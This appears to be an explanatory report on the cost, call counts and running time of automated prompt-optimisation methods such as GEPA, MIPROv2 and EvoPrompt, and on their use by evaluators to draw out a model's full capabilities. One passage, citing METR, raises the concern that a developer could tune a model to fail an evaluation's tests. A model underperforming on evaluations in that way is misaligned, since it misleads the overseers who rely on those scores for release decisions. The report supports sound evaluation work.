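# The cost and running time of automated prompt optimisation, and its use for eliciting capabilities in AI evaluations

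## What is automated prompt optimisation, and why would an evaluator use it?

Automated prompt optimisation improves a prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives with a task. A second language model reads a sample of the first model's attempts, looks for the causes of the failures and writes new instructions. A program then checks whether the new instructions score better than the old ones. This cycle can repeat dozens of times without a person editing the text. The method doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training, so it works even on a model that the user can access only through a paid interface.

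Software developers use automated prompt optimisation to make products more accurate. Evaluators, who test what AI models can do, need it for a different reason. Someone testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to know what the model can do at its best, and a poorly written prompt can hide part of that ability. But testing each new prompt means running the model again, which costs money and takes time. Evaluators therefore need to know whether they can afford to run such a search routinely before measuring a model, and whether the results justify the money and time.

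### How the search works

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model, called the subject model, solves school maths problems. The evaluator has 100 questions with known answers and reserves 50 as a test set, which the search never uses. Another 30 form the validation set, for choosing between prompts during the search, and the last 20 are for practice. The search starts from a seed prompt, which here is "Answer the question."

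In the first round the subject model attempts three practice questions and fails all of them. One question asked for a time in hours, and the model answered in minutes. On another the model had the right number but put it in the middle of a sentence, while the automatic grader looks only at the last line. On the remaining one the model answered straight away and slipped in a multiplication. The optimiser model, which may be a different model or another copy of the same one, receives the prompt, the three attempts and the correct answers. It writes a candidate: "Work through the problem step by step. Check which unit the question asks for. Put the final number alone on the last line." (Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers is known as chain-of-thought prompting.)

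In the rescoring step, the subject model answers the same three questions using the candidate prompt and gets two right. Three questions are too few to give a reliable score, so the program moves to full validation, which tests the candidate on all 30 validation questions. Suppose the seed prompt got 15 right and the candidate gets 21. The candidate then joins the pool of prompts that later rounds can build on.

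A subject-model call, which many papers call a rollout, is one attempt by the subject model at one question under one prompt. The search ends when it reaches its call budget, the maximum number of these calls, but it can end sooner if the best score stops rising. The evaluator then runs the prompt with the best validation score on the 50 test questions. This test matters because the search chose the prompt for its validation score, and some of its lead there will be luck. Sometimes no candidate beats the seed prompt and the search returns it unchanged, which is called a seed return, but the evaluator still pays for the calls.

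Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the problem formally. If only the prompt $\pi$ may change, it comes to

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\pi),m)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \#\text{rollouts} \le B.$$

Here $x$ is a task from the population $\mathcal{T}$, $\Phi(x;\pi)$ is the system's output for it under the prompt $\pi$, $m$ is what the grader uses to score that output (such as a correct answer or a set of software tests), and $\mu$ is a score from 0 to 1. The aim is to get the highest average score over all tasks in $\mathcal{T}$ using at most $B$ rollouts. One difficulty is that nobody can observe that average, so the search has to estimate it from a small validation set. Another is that $B$ counts runs of the system under test but not the optimiser model's own calls.

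Real optimised prompts are much longer than the one in the maths example. One system that Agrawal and colleagues tuned answers questions using facts from two different documents, and one of its steps writes the query for the second search. The seed prompt for that step was a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The optimised version for GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model, fills most of a page, and much of it explains the task, which the seed prompt did not. It tells the model to search for what the first document lacked and not to rephrase the original question. It also includes an example in which the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region.

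Researchers developed this kind of search over about three years. APE (2022) had a model guess instructions from pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and kept the guess that scored best. OPRO (2023) showed the optimiser model a list of earlier prompts with their scores and asked for a better one. EvoPrompt (2023) had a language model alter and combine prompts, using mutation and crossover from evolutionary algorithms. DSPy (2023) is a programming framework that treats prompts as settings for software to tune. Its optimiser MIPROv2 (2024) searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples. GEPA (2025) gives the optimiser model whole transcripts and the grader's written feedback, whereas the earlier methods relied mainly on scores. In its developers' comparison, GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every benchmark.

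### Capability elicitation and under-elicitation

Evaluators call this kind of work capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of, before or during an evaluation. Changing the prompt is one method. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a July 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, describes several others. An evaluator can let the model use a command line or the internet, generate several answers and pick the best, or have copies of the model criticise one another. An evaluator can also build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The institute cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. That range covers elicitation in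 general, so it is weak evidence about prompt rewriting alone.

Under-elicitation means measuring less than a model can do because the evaluator prompted or equipped it poorly. In the maths example, a right answer in the wrong place lowers the score for a reason unrelated to mathematical ability. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, calls such failures "spurious" in its elicitation guidelines. Spurious failures are unrelated to the underlying ability and have an easy fix that carries over to other tasks. METR's examples include refusals, broken formatting, and giving up with plenty of budget left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons incorrectly about a tricky technical concept. Prompt optimisation ought to be good at removing spurious failures, since a sentence of instruction is often enough to fix them. It is much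 less clear how far it helps with real ones. METR had not tested whether failures fall naturally into these groups, and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Under-elicitation does most harm when a score informs a decision about release. For example, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a policy for managing severe risks from the company's most capable models, rates each model low, medium, high or critical on several dangerous capabilities. A model rated low or medium can be released with suitable safeguards, while a high or critical rating triggers further review and mitigation first. On autonomy, medium corresponds to software tasks worth a few hours of human labour, and high to a range of tasks worth multiple days. If a model could do the longer tasks but lost track of its progress because the prompt didn't tell it to keep notes,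 evaluators would rate it medium and it would not get the further review.

METR gives three reasons for evaluators to count abilities that appear only after some coaxing. First, people may modify the model after release, or after stealing it, to make it more capable. Second, if the model is widely deployed, many users will try many prompts, and no one can predict what the cleverest users will find. Third, an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has tuned the model to fail the evaluation's particular tests, which is harder to get away with if the evaluator actively tries to draw the ability out.

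One objection to automated prompt optimisation is that it makes models harder to compare, because they may be tested under different prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU, sensibly recommends always scoring every model the same way, but deciding whether to use the same prompt based on the purpose of the evaluation. A model's results under a prompt that suits it badly are poor evidence of what it could do with a suitable one.

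### How much elicitation institutes and companies ask for

The AI Security Institute runs elicitation research in each of its main risk areas, including cyber, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. Its staff follow a checklist that includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study, guarding against leakage of test data, fixing egregious failures and trying every prompting technique that might help, such as chain-of-thought. They also report negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues do not repeat them. The Institute's post about this work does not list automated search as a technique. The Institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly across models and tasks. If the same holds for optimised prompts, an evaluator will have to pay for a new search for each new model and each new evaluation.

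The International Network's July 2026 guidance says evaluators can iterate on prompts by hand or with "LLM-based prompt optimisation". They should record every change, the reason for it and its effect, and split their data three ways: two to five items for initial exploration, roughly 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score alone. In the maths example, the tuning portion would contain the practice questions and the validation set, and the final portion would be the test set. The Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. However, its guidance is mainly for automated question-and-answer tests, and it leaves most of the special problems of agent evaluations to other documents.

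In Europe the standard has some legal weight. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation that minimises the risk of under-elicitation, with prompt engineering listed as an example. They also commit to matching the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios. This second commitment gets stricter as techniques become easier for outsiders to use.

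Companies make broadly similar promises in their own safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities as a feature these policies share. But many of the frameworks' commitments are hard to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks, including Microsoft's, against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and they found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

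Microsoft's framework lists "prompt optimization" as one way to elicit a capability, alongside fine-tuning, multi-agent setups and tools. It also says that the resources used for elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". Microsoft gives no figure in calls, dollars or hours, and "extrapolated" seems to allow a team to do a moderate amount of work and estimate the rest. If a prompt search is cheap, a poorly funded attacker can run one too, so an evaluator who skips it risks underestimating what such an attacker could get from the model. The attacker would also need sample tasks and some way to score the answers. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in their expertise in writing prompts and judging outputs, as well as in their access to computing power.

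Developers have reported doing less than they promise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) tabulates the elicitation methods that eight developers disclosed for models current in November 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported prompt engineering based on analysis of failure cases in its weapons-related tests, which is similar to the loop in the maths example. Google DeepMind reported prompt engineering for Gemini 2.5 Pro in weapons and cybersecurity tests. OpenAI said it applied prompting to GPT-5 where relevant, but did not specify the evaluations. The table lists no elicitation methods for the other five developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba), and no automated prompt search by any of the eight.

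### What "cheap enough" could mean

An evaluator could mean at least three things by calling a search affordable. The simplest is that the search costs little compared with the evaluation itself. A benchmark of 500 questions, with five attempts at each, takes 2,500 calls to the subject model. A search that uses 250 calls of similar length adds only 10% to that total, while one that uses 5,000 triples it. The International Network tells evaluators to weigh thoroughness against cost and acknowledges that outside evaluators are often short of resources. It leaves open whether a lighter evaluation that uses less compute counts as good practice.

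Time is a separate constraint, because evaluators often have only a limited window to test a new model before release. The European code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and in that time a team has to design or adapt its tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. A search that takes an afternoon fits easily into 20 days, but one that takes a week uses a quarter of them. Spending more money can speed up the search only so much, because each rewrite depends on earlier results.

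The most demanding sense is value for money compared with other kinds of elicitation. The same budget could pay for more attempts per task, a higher reasoning setting, a better scaffold, or a person to read the failed transcripts. METR's guidelines allow that person to fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success, without any search. A ten-dollar search is poor value if a careful hand-written prompt gets the same score, but one costing thousands may be worth buying for a model close to a threshold, where a few points could change the release decision.

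## Where do the calls and tokens go in one round?

A search can cost ten dollars or several thousand, depending on how often it runs the subject model, how much text each run involves and what the provider charges for that text. One formula combines these factors, and search methods differ mainly in the values that go into it.

### The cost formula

Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. They charge more for the tokens a model writes than for the tokens it reads. Suppose the prompt is $p$ tokens long, the question $q$ tokens and the model's answer $a$ tokens. If one input token costs $\alpha$ and one output token costs $\beta$, then a single subject-model call costs

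$$c = (p+q)\,\alpha + a\,\beta.$$

Scoring $k$ prompts on $s$ examples takes $k \times s$ of these calls. A round can also include full validation and calls to the optimiser model, so in general it costs

$$C_{\text{round}} = (ks + fV)\,c + r\,c_{\text{opt}}.$$

Here $V$ is the number of examples in the validation set, $f$ is the number of prompts fully validated in the round, and $r$ is the number of calls to the optimiser model. The cost $c$ is an average, because prompts and answers vary in length. The cost of one optimiser call, $c_{\text{opt}}$, is calculated in the same way as $c$, but with the optimiser's token counts and prices. In the first round of the maths example, $k=2$ (the seed prompt and the candidate), $s=3$, $f=1$, $V=30$ and $r=1$, so the round takes 36 subject-model calls and one optimiser call.

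One attempt at an example can involve several requests to the model, and $c$ must include them all. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, the predecessor of MIPROv2, and tested it on seven tasks. Classifying a flower from its measurements took one request per example. Answering a question from two Wikipedia articles took three, because the system first had to write search queries, and finding the evidence for a claim took four. If the grader is also a language model, each attempt also needs a grading call, whose price belongs in $c$.

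### GEPA: a cheap screen before an expensive check

GEPA starts by scoring the seed prompt on the whole validation set, so it makes $V$ calls before rewriting anything. Each round then follows the pattern of the maths example. GEPA tests a parent prompt from its pool on a minibatch of three randomly chosen training examples, then tests a candidate based on that prompt on the same three. If the candidate does no better than its parent, GEPA drops it, and the round has used six subject-model calls and one optimiser call. If it does better, GEPA also scores it on the whole validation set. Agrawal and colleagues used 300 validation examples on three of their six benchmarks, so a successful round there took 306 subject-model calls, 51 times as many as a failed one.

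Some rounds use calls and tokens without producing a new candidate. Zhou and Cheng (2026) point out in *Explore More, Validate Less* that when a parent prompt gets its whole minibatch right, the optimiser has no error to correct. This happens more often with strong models. A model that solves 80% of the examples will get a minibatch of three entirely right about half the time.

A sample of three questions also lets through many candidates that were just lucky. Suppose the parent and the candidate each have an even chance of solving any given question. If the parent gets at least one of the three wrong, the candidate will still beat it nearly 40% of the time and go on to a full validation.

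The table shows where the calls went when Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA on Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. The last column is an estimate that assumes six minibatch calls for every optimiser call and counts the rest as validation. The true shares are probably a little lower, because minibatches without mistakes also use calls.

| Benchmark | Task | Validation examples | Subject-model calls | Optimiser calls | Share spent on validation (at most) |
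|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | 300 | 6,871 | 64 | 94% |
| IFBench | Following precise rules about the output | 300 | 3,593 | 17 | 97% |
| HoVer | Finding the evidence for a claim | 300 | 7,051 | 50 | 96% |
| PUPA | Using an outside model without revealing private details | 111 | 2,426 | 38 | 91% |
| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 45 | 1,839 | 90 | 71% |
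| LiveBench-Math | Mixed mathematics | about 122 | 1,839 | 38 | 88% |

Agrawal and colleagues likewise report that most of the calls went to validation. GEPA uses those calls only to choose between prompts, since the optimiser model never receives the validation transcripts. The optimiser made only 17 to 92 calls per run across the two models they tested.

To make the comparison fair, Agrawal and colleagues counted the calls MIPROv2 used on each benchmark and gave GEPA the same budget, to within about 10%. The totals in the table therefore don't show how many calls GEPA needs. They also count attempts, each of which can take several requests to the model. The HoVer system makes four requests per attempt, two to write search queries and two to summarise documents, so 7,051 attempts came to roughly 28,000 requests.

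Users who run GEPA through DSPy set the budget in advance. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, the light, medium and heavy presets correspond to 6, 12 and 18 candidates. For a program with two prompts and 100 examples, these presets come to about 1,330, 1,740 and 2,045 calls. Going from light to heavy triples the number of candidates but increases the calls by only about half. Users can also set a hard limit, though the search may overshoot it slightly. In an example from LangWatch, a company that sells tools for testing AI applications, a limit of 48 calls led to 51 runs.

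### MIPROv2: write everything first, then search the combinations

MIPROv2 first collects demonstrations, the worked examples it combines with instructions, by running training examples through the subject model and keeping the transcripts of successful attempts. Each successful transcript takes two calls on average if the model succeeds 50% of the time, and twenty if it succeeds 5% of the time. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often work with tasks that a model rarely completes, so this step could require many calls. By default, DSPy puts up to four such transcripts in each set of demonstrations, plus up to four plain examples copied from the training data, which need no calls.

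The optimiser model then writes all the instructions, using a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code, some of the demonstrations and a randomly chosen tip such as "be concise". Because it writes them all at this stage, the remaining rounds need no optimiser calls ($r=0$). Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge that this also prevents later scores from improving the wording of the instructions.

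In the heavy setting that Agrawal and colleagues used, MIPROv2 prepares 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations for each prompt. That gives 324 combinations for a single prompt and about 105,000 for a program with two prompts, which is far too many to test them all. MIPROv2 therefore searches for the best combination with Bayesian optimisation. It uses a statistical model to predict how well each combination will score, chooses one to try based on those predictions, and updates the model with the result. By default, a trial runs one combination on 35 validation examples. After every five trials, MIPROv2 runs the combination with the best average so far on the full validation set. With 300 validation examples, five trials and the full validation use $5 \times 35 + 300 = 475$ calls.

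A small MIPROv2 run described by LangWatch executed the program 52 times, 10 to collect demonstrations and 42 for seven full evaluations, or six examples per evaluation. The final prompt contained no demonstrations, but MIPROv2 still collected them because the optimiser model uses them when it writes the instructions.

Research runs have been far larger. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, MIPROv2 used between 2,270 calls (on PUPA) and 6,926 (on HoVer). Opsahl-Ong and colleagues gave the original MIPRO and the methods they compared it with a budget of 20 to 50 passes through the training set. They generally used 500 training examples, so this meant 10,000 to 25,000 attempts, and some tasks needed three or four requests per attempt.

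The size of the validation set matters as much as the number of trials, and a software preset may set it without the evaluator noticing. According to an older version of DSPy's documentation, the light, medium and heavy presets cap MIPROv2's validation set at 100, 300 and 1,000 examples. Moving up a preset could therefore raise both the number of trials and the number of examples run in each full validation.

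### EvoPrompt: full validation for every candidate

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps a population of ten prompts in its experiments. In each round, which the paper calls an iteration, the optimiser model writes ten new prompts. One version of the method then keeps the best ten of the twenty, while another compares each new prompt only with the one it would replace and keeps the better of the two. Both versions score every new prompt on the whole validation set.

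Guo and colleagues give the total number of calls as $NT(1+V)$ for a population of $N$ prompts, $T$ rounds and $V$ validation examples. Each new prompt takes one optimiser call to write and $V$ calls to score. Their text classification tasks used ten prompts, ten rounds and 200 validation examples, which makes 20,100 calls, only 100 of them to the optimiser. Summarisation and simplification tasks had 100 validation examples and needed 10,100 calls, and a set of harder reasoning tasks had 50 and needed 5,100. The formula excludes scoring the initial population, which adds another 2,000 calls in the largest case.

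This design uses many calls because it has no short test to reject bad prompts early. If the optimiser model writes a prompt that makes the subject model answer in the wrong format every time, GEPA can discard it after three attempts, while EvoPrompt runs it on the whole validation set. The next table compares all three methods on the same validation set of 300 examples.

| Search | $k$ | $s$ | $f$ | $r$ | Subject-model calls |
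|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one round, candidate rejected | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| GEPA, one round, candidate accepted | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 306 |
| MIPROv2, five trials | 5 | 35 | 1 | 0 | 475 |
| EvoPrompt, one round of ten new prompts | 0 | – | 10 | 10 | 3,000 |

The term $fV$ is the largest in every row with a full validation. Zhou and Cheng, for instance, gave GEPA 30 full validations of 300 examples, or 9,000 calls, not counting minibatches. For an evaluator who wants a cheaper search, the first things to look at are how many prompts get full validation and on how many examples.

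### Why later rounds can cost more

The number of calls in a round is fairly predictable, but each call can become more expensive as the search goes on, partly because prompts get longer. GEPA can turn a one-line seed prompt into most of a page, and the evaluator pays for the extra text in every later call that uses it, including those in the final test. Demonstrations add even more. Eight demonstrations of 300 tokens each would add 2,400 tokens to every input, possibly many times the length of the question. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts, which consist mainly of instructions, were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's. The optimiser in *DelvePO* (2025) stores information in a memory during the search and includes it in the subject model's input, which the paper gives as the main reason the optimiser used more tokens than competing methods.

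The optimiser model's input can also grow. In methods like OPRO, the list of earlier prompts and scores gets longer every round. GEPA shows the optimiser only three transcripts at a time, but these can be very long if the subject model writes long answers.

Output tokens usually make up more of the bill than input tokens because each one costs more. *CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of an EvoPrompt search with GPT-4.1, based on 4–6 million input tokens and 2–3 million output tokens. Its total matches 5 million input tokens at $2 per million and 3 million output tokens at $8 per million. On those figures, output made up 38% of the tokens but about 70% of the cost.

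A search can make the answers longer by adding an instruction such as "Work through the problem step by step". The instruction adds only a few tokens to the prompt, but the subject model may then write several hundred tokens instead of five. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer even without such an instruction, and providers bill that reasoning as output. OpenAI says its prices apply to every reasoning level of a model unless otherwise noted, so a higher level costs more per question only because the model writes more.

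Researchers can reduce this cost by limiting how much the model writes. Zhou and Cheng turned off their Qwen model's thinking mode and capped answers at 4,096 tokens. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's best performance can't easily do the same, because cutting the reasoning short is a form of under-elicitation. The evaluator could search for a prompt with short reasoning and use long reasoning only in the final test, but the best prompt for one setting may not be the best for the other.

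### What prompt caching saves

When many requests begin with the same text, a provider can use prompt caching, which means storing the text's processed form and charging less to read it again. OpenAI charges separately for ordinary input, cached input and output tokens. According to Morph's *OpenAI API Pricing (2026)*, a vendor's page checked against OpenAI's price list on 31 October 2026, ordinary input for GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens and cached input cost $1. Storing the text cost 1.25 times the ordinary input price for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours.

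Caching suits full validation well because the same prompt is sent with hundreds of different questions. The prompt has to come before the question, since only the shared beginning of a request can be read from the cache. At the prices above, 30-minute storage saves money from the second use of the prompt, as $1.25 + 0.1$ is less than 2. Even for a minibatch of three, caching roughly halves the cost of the prompt tokens.

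However, every candidate is a new text, so the search has to pay to store each one. Even a small change near the start of a prompt prevents the cache from reusing what follows. The questions differ from call to call and get no discount when they appear for the first time. Most importantly, caching does nothing for output tokens, as the model has to write each answer afresh. (Reusing a parent's saved answers, as Zhou and Cheng do, is a different technique that avoids the call altogether.)

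### One search priced at two answer lengths

A search like GEPA's with 100 validation examples might run for 30 rounds and produce a candidate in each, with ten candidates passing the screen and getting full validation. Validating the seed prompt takes 100 calls, the minibatches take $30 \times 6 = 180$, and validating the accepted candidates takes $10 \times 100 = 1{,}000$. The total is 1,280 subject-model calls and 30 optimiser calls, close to DSPy's light preset.

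This example assumes that GPT-6.1 Sol is both the subject model and the optimiser model. Morph's page lists it at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The other figures are assumptions. The prompt averages 600 tokens over the search, and the question averages 200. The subject model writes 50 tokens per answer in the short-answer case and 8,000 in the long-reasoning case, most of them reasoning. In each optimiser call, the model reads 3,000 tokens in the short case and 27,000 in the long case, because the long transcripts include the reasoning. It writes 4,000 tokens per call in both cases.

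A short-answer call then costs

$$c = 800 \times \frac{\$2}{10^6} + 50 \times \frac{\$10}{10^6} = \$0.0016 + \$0.0005 = \$0.0021.$$

For a long-reasoning call the input costs the same $0.0016, but the output costs $0.08. Over the whole search, without caching, this comes to:

| | Short answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model, input | $2.05 | $2.05 |
| Subject model, output | $0.64 | $102.40 |
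| Optimiser model | $1.38 | $2.82 |
| **Total** | **$4.07** | **$107.27** |

When answers are short, the text the subject model reads is the largest cost, at half the total, but when it reasons at length, the text it writes accounts for 95%. On Morph's list, output costs five times as much as input for all four of the main GPT-6 models. The answers therefore cost more than the prompt and question together once they exceed a fifth of that combined length, here 160 tokens.

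Caching saves a large share of the cost only in the short-answer search. If Sol has the same 90% discount as Astra and every prompt stays cached as long as it is needed, caching saves about $1.34 in either search. That is a third of the short-answer total but just over 1% of the long-reasoning total. Halving the average reasoning length would save $51. So would OpenAI's half-price batch service, if the evaluator used it for all the subject-model calls and could wait for the results.

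The choice of optimiser matters more when the subject model is cheap and its answers are short. DSPy recommends a strong model for the optimiser and a cheap one for the subject, but warns that the optimiser then often costs more than the evaluation. In the example, if GPT-6 Astra, at $10 and $50 per million tokens, replaces Sol as the optimiser and uses the same number of tokens, the 30 optimiser calls cost $6.90 in the short-answer search, or 72% of a new total of $9.59. In the long-reasoning search they cost $14.10, or 12% of $118.55. A strong optimiser therefore adds relatively little to the cost of testing a reasoning model, but someone testing a cheap model on short questions might want to check whether a cheaper optimiser writes equally good prompts.

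Prices also vary widely between subject models. With the same token counts, using GPT-6 Astra instead of Sol in both roles would make both searches five times as expensive, at about $20 and $536. Using GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the four models, would reduce the costs to about $0.20 and $5.36. With Sol in both roles, raising the validation set from 100 to 300 examples increases the cost of the long-reasoning search from $107 to about $287. An EvoPrompt search with 20,000 subject-model calls of the same length would cost over $1,600, or about $42 with short answers.

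## What have whole runs cost?

Published totals for a single prompt search run from about 15 cents to a few hundred dollars, and most are under $20. Researchers usually keep the cost down by testing cheap models, so an evaluator can't budget for a frontier model from these totals alone. The token counts are more useful, because anyone can multiply them by another model's prices.

### An estimate for EvoPrompt

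The EvoPrompt estimate by Zehle and colleagues came to about $34 per task with GPT-4.1 at 2025 prices, and $300 with Claude Opus 4, a much more expensive model from Anthropic. It rests on token counts that Guo and colleagues published in 2023, for searches that ran until the score stopped improving. The table breaks down both totals, again using 5 million input tokens and 3 million output tokens:

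| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Input cost | Output cost | Total | Output share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $2 / $8 | $10 | $24 | $34 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4 | $15 / $75 | $75 | $225 | $300 | 75% |

The estimate uses the middle of the input range (4–6 million) but the top of the output range (2–3 million). With the lowest figure in each range, the totals would be $24 and $210.

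The token counts are out of date. Guo and colleagues ran their searches before either model existed, and a newer model may write much longer answers. Zehle and colleagues were also arguing for their own cheaper method, CAPO, which uses a technique called racing to drop weak prompts early.

### What other searches have cost

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts of cost. It introduces GRACE, a search method that generates one candidate prompt per round and keeps it only if it improves the validation score. After five rejections in a row, GRACE shortens the prompt and continues from the shortened version. The paper compares GRACE with four older methods on TREC, a task in which the model sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, such as a person or a place. The subject model was DeepSeek-V3 and the optimiser was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning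 model. GRACE tested at most 80 prompts and cost $2.80, while the older methods tested about 300 each and cost between $3.60 and $10.50.

The number of prompts tested is only a rough guide to a run's cost. APO, one of the older methods, tested far more prompts than GRACE but made fewer subject-model calls, 9,700 compared with 14,400. It uses a statistical rule to direct most of its calls to promising candidates. GRACE's prompts were also long, and it averaged about 480 input tokens per subject-model call, compared with 84 for EvoPrompt.

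The cheapest search is SPO, from *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses three questions and no answer key. In each round the optimiser rewrites the prompt, the subject model answers the three questions again, and a judge model compares the new answers with the old ones four times. That makes eight calls per round, or 80 over ten rounds. SPO cost $0.15 on average across five benchmarks, compared with $2.71 to $13.14 for older methods. Its average score was 66.9, slightly above the 66.6 of OPRO, the best of the older methods. The drawback for evaluators is that SPO looks for answers the judge prefers, and on a hard technical task the judge may prefer a wrong answer that is well presented.

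In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) used token logs to price GEPA searches on six benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 Mini as both subject and optimiser. At October 2026 prices, the searches cost between $5.20 and $17.70 each, and $64.50 in total. The most expensive was on AIME-2025, the competition mathematics benchmark, although it took only 1,839 attempts. The HoVer search took 7,051 attempts and cost $16.20. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote about 5,400 tokens per attempt on AIME-2025 and fewer than 700 on HoVer, including its output as optimiser.

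Dumitrescu and colleagues at UiPath, which sells AI agents, compared GEPA with their own method, ReAPO. ReAPO's optimiser is an agent that chooses which failures to read, which prompts to change and when to undo a change. On most benchmarks, ReAPO runs the system on the whole training set six times, once with the seed prompt and once after each of five rewrites, and uses no separate validation set. The six searches, one per benchmark, cost $17.40 in total. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the optimiser, ReAPO scored about as well as GEPA or better on five benchmarks and worse on PUPA, the privacy task.

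The cost can vary widely between tasks even when the number of rewrites is fixed. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), searches with three optimiser calls each cost from $0.21 on IFBench to $4.80 on PUPA, where the total includes an outside model's answers and a judge's grading. On AIME, the three optimiser calls alone used 498,000 input tokens, about 35 times as many as on a legal classification task. Other recent totals are also small. *UPA* (2026) reports $1.41 per dataset with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the most expensive search in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) cost less than $10.

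The next table collects these totals. Token counts are in millions and cover both the subject and the optimiser.

| Search | Reported by | Subject; optimiser | Task | Subject-model calls | Tokens in / out | Cost | Left out of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoPrompt (historical) | Zehle and colleagues, 2025, from 2023 token counts | GPT-4.1 for both (assumed) | One typical task | about 5,000–20,000 | 4–6 / 2–3 | $34 | Later use of the prompt |
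| EvoPrompt | Shi and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3; DeepSeek-R1 | TREC | 45,000 | 3.9 / 5.6 | $7.00 | Optimiser's reasoning |
| OPRO | Shi and colleagues, 2025 | the same | TREC | 45,000 | 7.3 / 6.2 | $8.60 | Optimiser's reasoning |
| APO | Shi and colleagues, 2025 | the same | TREC | 9,700 | 6.2 / 1.6 | $3.60 | Optimiser's reasoning |
| PromptAgent | Shi and colleagues, 2025 | the same | TREC | 33,600 | 27.3 / 3.8 | $10.50 | Optimiser's reasoning |
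| GRACE | Shi and colleagues, 2025 | the same | TREC | 14,400 | 7.2 / 1.2 | $2.80 | Optimiser's reasoning |
| SPO | Xiang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o-mini; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average of five benchmarks | about 30 | – | $0.15 | Final test |
| UPA | *UPA*, 2026 | GPT-4o-mini; GPT-4o | Average per dataset | – | – | $1.41 | Final test |
| RFDPO | *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, 2026 | GPT-4.1 Mini | AIME | – | 2.7 in total | $3.81 | Final test |
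| GEPA | Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4.1 Mini for both | AIME-2025 | 1,839 | 4.5 / 9.9 | $17.70 | Final test, cache discounts |
| GEPA | Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4.1 Mini for both | HoVer | 7,051 | 21.1 / 4.8 | $16.20 | Final test, cache discounts |
| ReAPO | Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4.1 Mini for both | AIME-2025 | 270 | 2.1 / 1.1 | $2.60 | Final test, cache discounts |

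### Why the figures differ so widely

Token prices explain much of the spread. The table lists two EvoPrompt searches, at $34 and $7, and the $7 search was the larger. It used 3.9 million input and 5.6 million output tokens, which would have cost about $53 at the GPT-4.1 prices that Zehle and colleagues used. Even the same open-weight model can have different prices, because several companies may host it. *MO-CAPO* (2026) lists four hosts for a Mistral model in January 2026, with output prices from $0.18 to $0.60 per million tokens.

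The settings of a search can affect its cost as much as the method does. PromptAgent was the most expensive method in the comparison by Shi and colleagues, at $10.50, and the cheapest of the older methods in the one by Xiang and colleagues, at $2.71. Shi and colleagues had changed its settings to give it a budget similar to those of the other older methods. In both comparisons the researchers' own method was the cheapest, which is a reason to treat the rankings with some caution.

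Some methods also send far more text with each call. In *HERO*, Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026) compared their method of the same name with several others on four benchmarks for writing database queries and Python code. One of these, ACE, builds up a "playbook" of lessons and keeps sending it back to the models. It used 20,800 to 38,500 tokens per call, while most of the other methods used 1,800 to 3,400. On BIRD-SQL, a database benchmark, each method had a budget of 5,400 attempts. If every attempt took one call of average length, GEPA would use about 13 million tokens and ACE about 208 million. ACE still scored lower than GEPA on three of the four benchmarks.

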